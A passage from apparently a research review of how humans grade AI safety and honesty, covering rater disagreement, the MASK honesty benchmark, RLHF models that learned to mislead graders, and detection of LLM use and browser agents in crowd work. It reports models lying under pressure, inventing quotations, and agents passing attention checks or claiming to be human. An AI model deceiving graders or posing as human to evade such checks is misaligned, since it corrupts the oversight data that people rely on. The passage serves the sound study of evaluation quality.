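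The raters who remained still disagreed a great deal, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.24. Some of this disagreement was related to age and ethnicity. Agreement was 0.33 among Black raters aged 18 to 27, compared with 0.24 between them and everyone else. People who click at random don't agree more with their own group than with outsiders, so carelessness is a poor explanation for that gap.

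The differences between groups also depended on the question. When a woman and a man rated the same kind of image, the probability that the woman gave the higher rating was 0.55 for harm to the rater and 0.52 for harm to others, where 0.5 means no difference. People apparently knew that not everyone shared their reaction.

### DICES and the safety experts

For the 2023 *DICES Dataset* paper, people judged the chatbot's last reply in written conversations by answering 16 questions about kinds of harm. A "yes" to any of them counted as a flag. The researchers measured how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time. They removed 19 people, mainly for answering too quickly or giving the same answer throughout.

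In one conversation, the user suggested looking for the lynching tree, and the model cheerfully said it would be there when the user got back. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) report in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* that 71% of Black graders called this unsafe, as did 70% of Latine, 59% of Asian and 44% of White graders. A team of only White graders would have passed it by majority vote. With about 25 people in each group, the gap between Black and White graders is only about two standard errors, and the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration. Across the whole dataset, the groups differed only slightly in how closely they matched the safety experts' grades.

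The larger gap was between the graders and the experts, who write the rules for such work at Google.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of graders: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Majority of graders: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

Wang and colleagues argue that the graders and the experts had different expertise. The experts flagged a friendly exchange about fireworks because it involved regulated goods, although the law on fireworks varies between American states. Agreement between graders and experts was lowest (0.13) on the company's policy guidelines, which depend on internal context that outsiders may lack. If the organiser had used the experts' grades as the correct answers for hidden reference items, careful graders would have failed them.

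In DIVE, by contrast, the professional raters were more lenient than the recruits. Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2024 that 25% of images were judged safe by most of the professionals but unsafe by the recruits, with most disagreement over bias. The selection of images explains part of this, because the researchers favoured ones that somebody had submitted as harmful and the professionals had then disputed. The two datasets don't support a general rule that experts are stricter, or more lenient, than other people.

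The DICES team acknowledged that more work was needed to separate sincere differences of belief from noise caused by grader error, poor task design or bad items. Removing 19 graders dealt with the most obvious carelessness, but the other 104 could still have been careless at times.

### Allowing for more than one right answer

One way to make further progress is to give each group its own right answer. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, assume that a person gives their group's answer on a share θ (theta) of items and otherwise falls back on a habit. If that habit produces the group's answer with probability h, the chance that a person's grade matches the group's answer is

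θ + (1 − θ)h

The program estimates the groups' answers and each person's θ together. A minority grader who regularly disagrees with the majority but agrees with others in the minority can therefore keep a high θ. In simulations with 150 graders, a fifth of them in a minority, the estimates of θ correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one right answer for everyone.

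The simulated graders behaved just as the program assumes, which made the test easier than real grading. Even so, the program was less accurate about the minority's answers. Each item had only five grades, so about 33% of items had no grade from the minority and 41% had just one. The program also depends on dividing graders into the right groups. Eva's belief that adults should read the label on a bottle of bleach may have little to do with her age or ethnicity, and in that case the program will misclassify her dissent as carelessness.

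Oesterling and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting readable rules to each person's grades. They had GPT-4o grade answers once with an instruction to treat weapons as safe and once with an instruction to treat drugs as safe, and the difference showed in the fitted rules. Each rule can only mark an answer as unsafe, so Iris would have an extra rule about changing the subject, Eva would lack a rule about household products, and Ana would have no rules. But the researchers describe their DICES data as coming from all 123 people, so some of the rules they found may belong to the 19 whom the DICES team removed.

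### Signs that separate carelessness from dissent

An organiser can look for several signs without fitting a model. The table also includes people who misread the rubric, because they are easily mistaken for dissenters.

| | Clicks at random | Always presses "safe" | Sincerely disagrees | Misreads the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut items | Half wrong | All harmful ones wrong | Nearly all right | Wrong where the misreading matters |
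| Disagreements with others | On easy and hard items alike | On harmful answers of every kind | On a few topics | On one kind of answer |
| Repeated items | Match half the time | Always match | Usually match | Usually match |
| Reasons, if asked | Missing or vague | Missing or vague | Specific to the answer | Specific, and show the misreading |

Suppose Eva grades 200 answers, 40 of them about household products, and disagrees with her colleagues on 20. If those 20 were spread evenly, about four would concern household products. If 16 do, the chance of that happening by luck is far below one in a million. A cluster among only five disagreements is much weaker evidence, because three or more would fall on that topic by luck about 6% of the time, and an organiser who checks a dozen topics will often find a cluster of that size. With so few disagreements, it is safer to note the topic and check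 whether the pattern continues in the next batch.

A grader whose disagreements cluster on long answers or at the end of a shift is probably skimming or tired. Hard topics cause disagreement among all graders, so the organiser should compare Eva's record on household products with her colleagues' records on the same answers.

The reasons a grader gives are the only sign in the table likely to separate a dissenter from someone who misread the rubric. They can also show that a grader who looks careless was not, as with the psychiatrist who gave 92% of answers the same rating on one scale and later explained why.

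Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision and may invent a justification afterwards. This matters if the organiser wants to know what caused the grade, but less if the organiser wants to know whether the grader read the answer. Even an invented justification shows some reading if it refers to a particular sentence near the end. The organiser should ask for reasons on some ordinary grades as well as on disagreements, or graders will learn to take a request for a reason as a sign of disapproval.

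A second question on the form can help tell careless graders from sincere dissenters. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) studied people who labelled comments on political videos, first for themselves and then as they thought supporters of another party would. Some groups predicted better than others, with Independents matching Republicans' own labels more closely than Democrats did. Predicting what a written policy requires should be easier, since a grader can look it up. A safety form could ask whether the answer breaks the policy and whether the grader personally objects to the answer. For the bleach answer, Eva would say yes to the first question and no to the second, which takes one more click and no more reading.

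### The case for one enforced standard

Many organisers have good reasons to insist on a single standard. A developer that compares this year's model with last year's needs the same kinds of answer to count as harmful both times. Röttger and colleagues add that disagreement in a prescriptive project is useful, because the organiser learns from it that either the graders or the guidelines need correcting. The organiser can't learn this if graders can defend any grade as a sincere opinion. People outside the project can also read a written standard and challenge it, whereas an average of opinions depends on who was hired.

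Recording opinions properly is also expensive. DIVE paid 707 people $22.50 each, or about $16 per image. Most projects use three to five graders per item. If 30% of the public would object to an answer, about 17% of random five-person teams would include no one who objects.

Critics reply that whoever writes the standard may leave out the people it affects. The professional raters in DIVE passed many images that the recruits considered biased. Wang and colleagues cite research in which community members recognised gang-related objects in Twitter images that trained social work students had missed. No rubric covers every case either, so even if the organiser enforces it strictly, graders will use their own judgement on the cases it omits.

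Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that a model of harm also covers what those groups flag. This could inflate the count of harmful answers. If 12 groups each wrongly flagged 3% of acceptable answers, independently of each other, 31% of acceptable answers would get at least one flag. The method would also ignore dissenters who are more lenient than the majority, so Eva's view that the bleach answer is acceptable could never change the result.

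The critics' evidence supports revising a standard more than it supports letting each grader choose one. For a published count of harmful answers, the organiser should hold Iris to the policy and record her objection separately. If she keeps flagging answers that change the subject, and can explain why, the organiser can take the question to whoever writes the policy. If they decide she is right, her 15 flags become correct and her colleagues' passes on the same answers become errors.

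## Why is honesty harder to grade than harmfulness?

Iris and her colleagues disagreed about harm, but they could all see the whole exchange they were judging. Graders of honesty often can't see everything they need. They may need to know whether a claim is true, what the model had read and what it actually did. Even a careful reader can't get these facts from the answer, because a false answer can read much like a true one when both are well written, and the answer may not show what the model read or did.

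### True answers and honest answers

An answer is true if it matches the facts. It is honest if the model says what it believes and doesn't create a false impression.

An answer can be false but honest. Suppose a user asks when a castle closes. The model reads the castle's website, which nobody has updated since the summer, and replies that it closes at six. The castle now closes at five, but the model reported what it had good reason to believe.

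An answer can also be true but misleading. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a tent will keep out heavy rain. According to the product sheet given to the chatbot, the tent is for dry weather only, but the chatbot replies, truthfully, that hundreds of campers have given the tent five stars. The customer will then think the tent is waterproof.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that separates the two qualities. They measure accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing its statement with its belief. Whether language models have beliefs as people do is disputed, so the researchers use a practical definition: a belief is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. The test works like this:

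1. A prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement that hides an awkward fact.
2. The researchers ask the same model about that fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record no belief.
3. A judge model extracts what each reply says about the fact, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

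Of ten leading models of the time, the most honest lied on 26.6% of the 1,500 examples and the least honest on 63.0%. Across a larger group, models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). An organiser who graded only whether answers were true could have concluded that more computing power went with more honesty.

The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. The test covers only outright falsehoods, so the tent answer would pass.

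### What the text can and cannot show

Human graders can't make this comparison if they see only the answer given under pressure. What they need depends on the question.

| Question for the grader | What the grader needs |
|---|---|
| Does the answer contradict itself or the user's message? | The prompt and the answer |
| Does the model claim an ability it lacks? | A list of what the model can do |
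| Is the claim true? | A reliable source |
| Did the model do what it says it did? | A record of its actions |
| Did it leave out something important that it knew? | The documents it had read |
| Does it take the claim to be true? | Its answers to the same question without pressure |

Graders can answer only the first question from the text alone. The contract answer described earlier is easy to grade because both contradictory claims are in the text: the model writes that it can't open attachments and then that it has read one.

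A rubric also has to cover more than false statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes making things up, leaving things out, and misleading people with technically true statements, as in the tent example. *ASSERT* (2026) includes a rubric for deception in conversation and compares what a model says with a "reference basis", the facts available for judging it. The rubric covers omissions and false claims to have verified something, which a count of plain falsehoods would miss.

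Other rules keep graders from marking honest mistakes as deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) covers models that carry out tasks with software tools, and its graders work from the record of what the model did. Under its rules, a model is not being deceptive when it fails a task, admits that the work is incomplete, or relies on a corrupted result that it had no reason to doubt, so the castle answer would pass. Silence counts as concealment only if the model knew an important fact and its reply left the user with a false understanding.

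*AgentDecept* makes no claim about what a model intends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why intent is so hard to label. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve some goal. But a model that says something false may be playing a role it was given, as in an example the paper takes from MASK, or the prompt may have changed what it believes. Most graders can avoid the question of intent, because the customer ends up with the wrong idea about the tent whatever the model intended.

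Graders who are asked whether an answer was meant to deceive may end up grading whether it is true. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a language model judged from text alone whether statements were deceptive. Its explanations focused on whether the statements were factually correct, and it often accepted personal opinions as truthful. A human grader who sees only the text would have little more evidence of intent.

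Records can be wrong too. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a model play a text adventure and eventually declare whether its quest was complete. A second model translated the player's messages into game commands. In one game the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", but the second model recorded that the player had stopped and declared the quest complete with 75% confidence. Of 256 recorded verdicts in one series, eight came from the second model's reading and three were ambiguous. Graders should therefore see the original messages as well as any summary.

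Graders also need to know what the model had been told. When Bronder's player hadn't been told what counted as completing the quest, it gave a false verdict in 18 of 59 games. With one added sentence explaining the rule, it gave none in 58 games, partly because it declared a verdict far less often (in 10 games instead of 43). Still, a grader can't fairly call "quest complete" dishonest without knowing whether the player had been given the rule.

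### Confident wording

Sources and records help only if graders consult them, and graders have less reason to do so when an answer sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer in different styles, including cautious and assertive. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. This table excludes refusals.

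| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking of the styles by accuracy was the reverse of the researchers' ranking. The crowdworkers rated the cautious answers least accurate, but the researchers found them most accurate, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Even if all their flags were correct, the crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with 57% in cautious ones.

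These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles, and knew what they hoped to find. The gap between the two counts was about 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, which is a little over two standard errors.

Inattention doesn't explain the missed errors well. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers included some answers to the wrong question, and graders rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. Graders also marked them down for factual errors, although moving an answer to a different question doesn't make it false. A poor overall impression seems to have lowered the factual grade, so a good impression could raise it.

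The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they had little financial incentive to do so. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes. That is little time to read two answers, look for seven kinds of error in each and verify the facts, and a worker could have read both answers in full without checking any of their claims.

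A grader can miss a false claim because it is worded confidently. In signal detection terms, confident wording reduces the apparent evidence of an error, which can then fall below even a reasonable threshold for flagging one. Attention checks and calibration on harmful answers don't prepare a grader for this.

### Models trained to win approval

Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, which reflects people's past choices between answers. If those people preferred answers that merely sounded right, the language model may learn to produce such answers.

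In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with reading or teaching experience had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. Everyone earned more for correct decisions.

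| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments like those that had convinced earlier judges | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Answers like those chatbot users prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers hardly any more accurate. The graders didn't get lazier. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). The trained models invented statistics and quotations in some of their arguments, and their faulty programs often passed every test the graders wrote.

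The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which would take almost 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The time limit let graders on that task look up a quotation but not read the whole passage, so the experiment shows how people grade when they have to take much of an argument on trust.

The strongest criticism concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. One of the original researchers told them that this setup followed an earlier study in which human judges couldn't see the whole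 story either.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the full stories therefore seems to explain most of the improvement. However, they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human grading.

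Their result casts serious doubt on the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but much less on the finding about graders. Regardless of how the trained models came to write those arguments, people who were trying hard and were paid to be right approved about two thirds of the wrong ones.

### Help from evidence, a model or feedback

If graders miss errors because checking takes too long, an organiser could do some of the checking for them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Crowdworkers judged whether each sentence was accurate and got 75.1% right on their own. A model that searched the web got 87.7% right, but it did worse than people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest.

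The researchers tried nine kinds of help on those 280 sentences, and only one clearly raised graders' accuracy. Showing graders the model's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. With this evidence, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's verdict was right, and was 64.0% where the verdict was wrong, slightly above the 61.5% graders reached without help.

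When graders also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the model was right, but they did significantly worse than they had without help where it was wrong. They had trusted the model's fluent reasoning instead of the fluent answer they were grading.

The benefit of evidence alone is modest and may not last. With nine kinds of help tested, at least one would differ this much from no help by chance about one time in five. In a later round, people from the same pool, who had more practice by then, judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult ones, and showing them the model's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. An organiser who provides help should keep some graders unaided to check whether the help still works.

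Feedback on the facts is another possibility. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others.

| | Persuaded by the model that was always right | Persuaded by the model that was always wrong |
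|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

The participants had all passed attention checks, but without feedback they didn't learn to distrust a model that was wrong every time. Graders usually work without feedback too. However, the participants were taking advice, not grading. In another of the experiments, a conversation persuaded people much more than a bare hint did, and reading a finished answer may persuade them more than a hint but less than a conversation.

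These people learned from feedback how much to trust a particular model. They may not have become better at recognising falsehoods, because the researchers found little sign that true claims were more persuasive than false ones. A grader who learns to distrust one model could start flagging its true answers as well.

### Twenty-eight cases and an opening screen

Honesty rubrics depend on graders remembering fine distinctions, such as the one between a brief answer and a misleading omission. Bronder's study includes a small test of whether it matters where the rules appear, though its coders were classifying the closing messages of games rather than grading honesty. For example, they had to decide whether a player that had failed its quest was presenting the journey as meaningful instead.

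Bronder had accepted 21 of 28 such cases. A second person, a professional game designer, accepted 26, while two language models accepted 18 and 15. An audit then found that the rules shown beside each case were in an expert's shorthand. The human coder saw the plain-language versions only on an opening screen that was gone before coding began, while the models had them throughout.

Bronder tested whether the missing rules explained the 26 acceptances and concluded instead that the game designer had a more lenient threshold. The designer reviewed the nine cases on which the two had disagreed, this time with the plain-language rules in view. The designer spent 2.6 times as long on each case but reversed only two of the seven acceptances that Bronder had rejected, and one of the two decisions where the designer had been stricter.

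One person and nine cases are too few to settle the question. People may also stand by decisions they have already made, so a fairer test would give some new coders the full rules from the start and others only the shorthand. Keeping the rules on every screen takes almost no effort and is worth doing anyway, but an organiser shouldn't expect it to make graders use the same threshold.

### The same answer with one planted claim

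An organiser can be sure of the correct grade for an honesty reference item by planting the error. The design below is a proposal based on the results above, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

The organiser can take an answer that experts have checked against its sources and the record of what the model did, then write a second version that differs in one claim. For example, a user might ask a model to compare two prams. The original answer ends, "I haven't checked whether either pram has been recalled." The second version ends, "I checked for recalls and found none." The record contains no such check, so the second version is dishonest even if neither pram has ever been recalled. To test for truth instead, the organiser can change a fact, such as the weight of one pram.

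Each grader should see either the original answer or the copy with a planted claim, chosen at random, because seeing both would reveal the test. If graders flag 70% of the copies and 10% of the originals, the 60-point gap must come from the planted claims or from luck, since the answers are otherwise the same.

The organiser can also keep the same answer and change the record. "I recalculated your spreadsheet and the total is correct" is honest if the record shows the calculation and dishonest if it doesn't. A grader who judges by tone will give the answer the same grade in both cases.

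Writing each twin in both a cautious and a confident style would isolate the effect of wording better than Hosking and colleagues could. Their instructions changed how many errors the models made as well as how the answers sounded, whereas this method keeps the error the same.

### Did not check, or could not

A grader who misses a planted claim may not have tried to check it, or may have had no means of checking it. To tell these apart, the organiser can attach the evidence to some items, such as the relevant page of a manual or the part of the record that lists the model's searches. Here is how four imaginary graders might do:

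| Grader | Originals flagged (of 20) | Planted claims flagged without evidence (of 20) | Planted claims flagged with evidence (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who doesn't check | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Chloe, who lacks the facts | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Noor, who looks things up | 1 | 15 | 19 |
| Omar, who suspects everything | 11 | 12 | 12 |

Ana and Chloe look the same without the evidence. Chloe catches nearly all the planted claims once she has it, so she was willing to check and lacked only the facts. Omar catches as many planted claims as a mediocre grader would, but he flags the originals almost as often.

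For this to work, the organiser has to attach evidence to originals as well, or graders will learn that an attachment means a planted error. The evidence should be short and contain no verdict, given what happened when Jain and colleagues showed one. A grader who can't understand the evidence will look like Ana, so the form could ask graders to select the sentence that supports or contradicts the claim. A grader who could have searched but didn't bother will look like Chloe unless the organiser records whether graders looked anything up. Twenty items of each kind are enough to detect a gap as large as Chloe's, but a rise from 20% to 50% would be only about two standard errors.

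The form should also include "cannot tell", because a grader without the facts would otherwise have to guess. Careless graders can choose this option to avoid work on ordinary items, but it isn't an acceptable answer when the attached evidence answers the question.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make naturally. Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own models' errors. Human graders could have the same problem. A language model can write more natural false answers. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a prompt telling a model to give a factually incorrect answer in a way that appears honest. An organiser can also start with a real answer in which an expert has found one false claim, then correct that claim to make the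 honest version.

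## Do the checks still work when graders can hand the task to a language model?

The checks described so far assume that the person who enters a grade also decided on it. Suppose Ana, who used to press "safe" without reading, now gives each item to a chatbot and enters whatever grade it suggests. In the data, she now looks like one of the best graders on the team, because she passes the attention checks, scores well on the reference items, usually gives a repeated item the same grade, and can give a good reason for a grade if the organiser asks.

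### A model compared with a model

A chatbot's answer to an ordinary survey replaces one person's opinion, but it can do more damage in safety grading, because researchers treat human grades as the correct answers when they test judge models. If some of those grades came from a language model, they are partly comparing one model with another, and any mistake the two models share will look like agreement with human graders.

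Suppose graders choose between "safe" and "unsafe" and are right 90% of the time, a judge model is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A grader and the judge agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 78% of the time. Now suppose 40% of the grades secretly come from the same model as the judge. Those grades always match the judge's, so agreement rises to (0.6 × 78%) + (0.4 × 100%), or 87%, and the judge appears nine points better though it hasn't improved. If the graders had used a different model, the rise would depend on how many mistakes the two models share.

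Some projects allow graders to consult a model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 fact checkers through Prolific and let them use AI tools, but did not allow them to rely on the tools exclusively. The researchers excluded four people for failing simple attention checks, but such checks can't show whether the other 420 followed the rule about AI. Grades like these combine the judgment of a person and a model, so they are a poor test of a similar model.

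### The summarising experiments of 2023

The best-known early estimate comes from a summarising task rather than a grading one. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and summaries written by ChatGPT, then ran it on the workers' 46 summaries. It classed 21 (46%) as machine-written with a cut-off of 50% probability, and 15 (33%) with a cut-off of 98%. Keystroke records gave some support, because the classifier labelled all five summaries that involved no pasting as human.

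The range of 33 to 46% doesn't carry over to grading. The researchers chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so workers had an unusually strong reason to delegate it. Their classifier also needed a paragraph of text from each worker, so it can't check a grader who only clicks "harmful". The rate among graders could be lower because clicking is easy, or higher because reading a 600-word answer takes effort.

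In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to discourage the practice. They gave the same task to 720 people on Prolific, randomly divided into nine groups. The table shows the estimated share of summaries that came from a language model.

| | Ordinary page | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
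|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked not to use language models | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the estimated share of model-written summaries by more than 40%, but about one in six still appeared to come from a model. The measures also had drawbacks. People who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, even in summaries classified as human-written, and disabling pasting removed a useful sign that someone had used a model. Asking people afterwards was unreliable. Of 31 workers whose completion times or pasted text showed that they had almost certainly used a model, only 11 admitted it.

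### Pasted text and keystrokes

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded copying, pasting and typing in a survey about drones that ran in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use when someone copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or said they had used AI. This rule flagged 8% of 50 people who took the survey on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 who took it on Mechanical Turk.

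*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* supports the lower figure for Prolific. Its keystroke records cover 928 people in three studies from May to July 2025, and about 9% submitted text they had apparently not composed themselves. That is well below the 2023 estimates for the same platform, but writing a few sentences about yourself is easier than summarising a medical abstract. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports a much higher figure from a Prolific pilot, where 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This is best read as an upper limit on language model use, because people copy and paste for many reasons, and 30.7% of Xu and Malkin's respondents did so at least once.

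The two keystroke studies found opposite results on how well suspected AI users perform. In the Prolific studies, they scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than other participants. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67.4% of them passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others. The platform probably explains much of the difference, because 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin think some of them used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. A grade is also a multiple-choice answer, so a grader who wrote a polished comment may still have clicked the grade at random, which an easy reference item can still catch.

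Keystroke records are much less useful when a grader only clicks. The grader doesn't paste or type anything, so the organiser can see only whether they copied the item. A grader checking honesty may have copied a claim into a search engine, as a careful grader should. A minimum reading time would not have caught Xu and Malkin's suspects, who took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though this difference could be chance.

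An organiser can get more evidence about whether graders used a language model by asking them to write a reason for their grade on some items and recording whether they type or paste it. Xu and Malkin advise against disabling pasting. When they disabled it for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

### Agents that take the whole survey

Ordinary attention checks rarely catch browser agents, which are programs in which a language model reads a web page, chooses responses and operates the controls without a person. CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants, describes a 2025 study by Sean Westwood in which an agent passed 99.8% of attention checks over 6,000 trials. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* that even three small, freely downloadable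 models passed every text and image attention check.

Other safeguards do better, but none reliably catches every agent. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents by having each complete a survey 40 times in January and February 2026. Five agents used open software, three with a downloadable model and two with a commercial model. The other four were closed commercial products.

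| Check | Open agents caught | Mixed agents caught | Closed agents caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's reCAPTCHA score, which estimates whether a visitor is a bot | 16% | 0% | 65% |
| Record of attempts to paste | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Most effective of six hidden instructions | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Tick box invisible to people | 60% | 88% | 44% |
| Picture that resembles an optical illusion but isn't one | 19% | 11% | 11% |
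| Question about AI use | 0% | 20% | 3% |

Every agent failed at least one check in some of its runs, but no check reliably caught all nine. Even the invisible tick box, which caught each agent at least once, caught one of them in only 3% of its runs. Rilla and colleagues therefore recommend using several checks and paying most attention to written answers, which differed from people's more than the agents' timing or ratings did. That comparison is between group averages, so an organiser can't tell from it how many agents could be identified by their writing.

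Visual puzzles may work better than the illusion result suggests. *Brief Commentary* proposes "cognitive traps" for agents, six questions that are easy for people but hard for models that process images. Together they caught 97.1% of 526 agents, while traditional attention checks caught 2.3%. The picture in Rilla and colleagues' survey caught 14% of runs overall. Six independent questions that each caught 14% would catch only about 60%, so the number of questions can't explain the whole difference. The traps may have been harder, or the agents weaker. An organiser should test such questions on current agents before relying on them, because models are getting better at interpreting images.

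### Do agents say what they are?

Xu and Malkin ran three commercial agents on their survey a total of 270 times in February 2026. Google's Gemini agent declined every time because the consent form showed that the survey was meant for people. Anthropic's Claude agent finished 35 of its 90 runs, and Perplexity's finished 28. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent reported that an AI had helped.

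Rilla and colleagues, working at almost the same time, got such a report in only about 20 of 360 runs. The choice of agents explains some of this, but Perplexity's agent took part in both studies, and it disclosed AI use in 27 of 28 completed surveys for Xu and Malkin and in about 8% of runs for Rilla and colleagues. The more likely explanation is that Rilla and colleagues had instructed their agents to identify as human, while Xu and Malkin had not. Asking about AI use therefore finds agents whose users haven't told them to hide it, but a "no" is weak evidence that the grader is human.

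A request not to use AI also stops some agents. When Xu and Malkin's survey included this request, Claude declined all 30 times, and Perplexity's agent finished only 7 of 30 runs. Among people on Prolific, suspected AI use was 8% in the group without the request and zero in the group with it. Each group had only 50 people, so the difference is four people and could be chance. Both measures are worth including because each adds only one question or page.

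### How common are agents?

Agents that can pass as human may not be doing much paid work. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports a search for agents among 5,200 respondents in 13 samples. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person had probably not written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from a 13th. Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, puts the share of agents at or below 1% everywhere except Mechanical Turk.

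Prolific funded the study and built the study's detection tool, so it has an interest in the result. But in 2025 Xu and Malkin also found no agents among their respondents and far more suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk. The study's main check examines the browser for signs of automation, so it may miss a person who asks a chatbot for answers in another window. This could be why the study's figure is so far below the 9% from keystroke records.

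Agents may become more common as they get cheaper. Rilla and colleagues' commercial set-ups cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey, and the open ones cost only electricity. For now, two researchers interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* consider careless people the bigger problem. Attention checks still catch those people unless they ask a chatbot.

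### Four numbers in a video

Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. One of their checks is a short video that shows four numbers one after another, and the viewer has to type them. According to Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed this check in the March version of the study, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs.

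That is a large gap, but the chance that an applicant who fails is an agent depends on how common agents are among applicants. Suppose 1,000 people and agents apply to grade answers and pass at those rates.

| Applicants | People who fail | Agents that fail | Share of failures that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 people, 10 agents | 20 | 8 | 29% |
| 840 people, 160 agents | 17 | 133 | 89% |

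On a platform with few agents, most graders who fail will be people who looked away or mistyped a number, so graders who fail should get a second try. A failure is strong evidence of an agent when the platform has many of them. A pass is reassuring in both cases, though about 27 of the 160 agents in the second row would also pass.

The check shows that a person was probably there while the video played, but not who chose the grades afterwards. Ana would pass it easily. Repeating the video at intervals would help against agents that take over later, but not against a person who consults a chatbot.

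Celebi and colleagues also recommend first running a small study with many checks, then inviting only the participants who gave good data to the main study. Organisers of safety grading could build these checks into their qualifying test, but they would still need checks during the real work, because graders may start handing the task to a language model once they are hired.

### Detectors and written reasons

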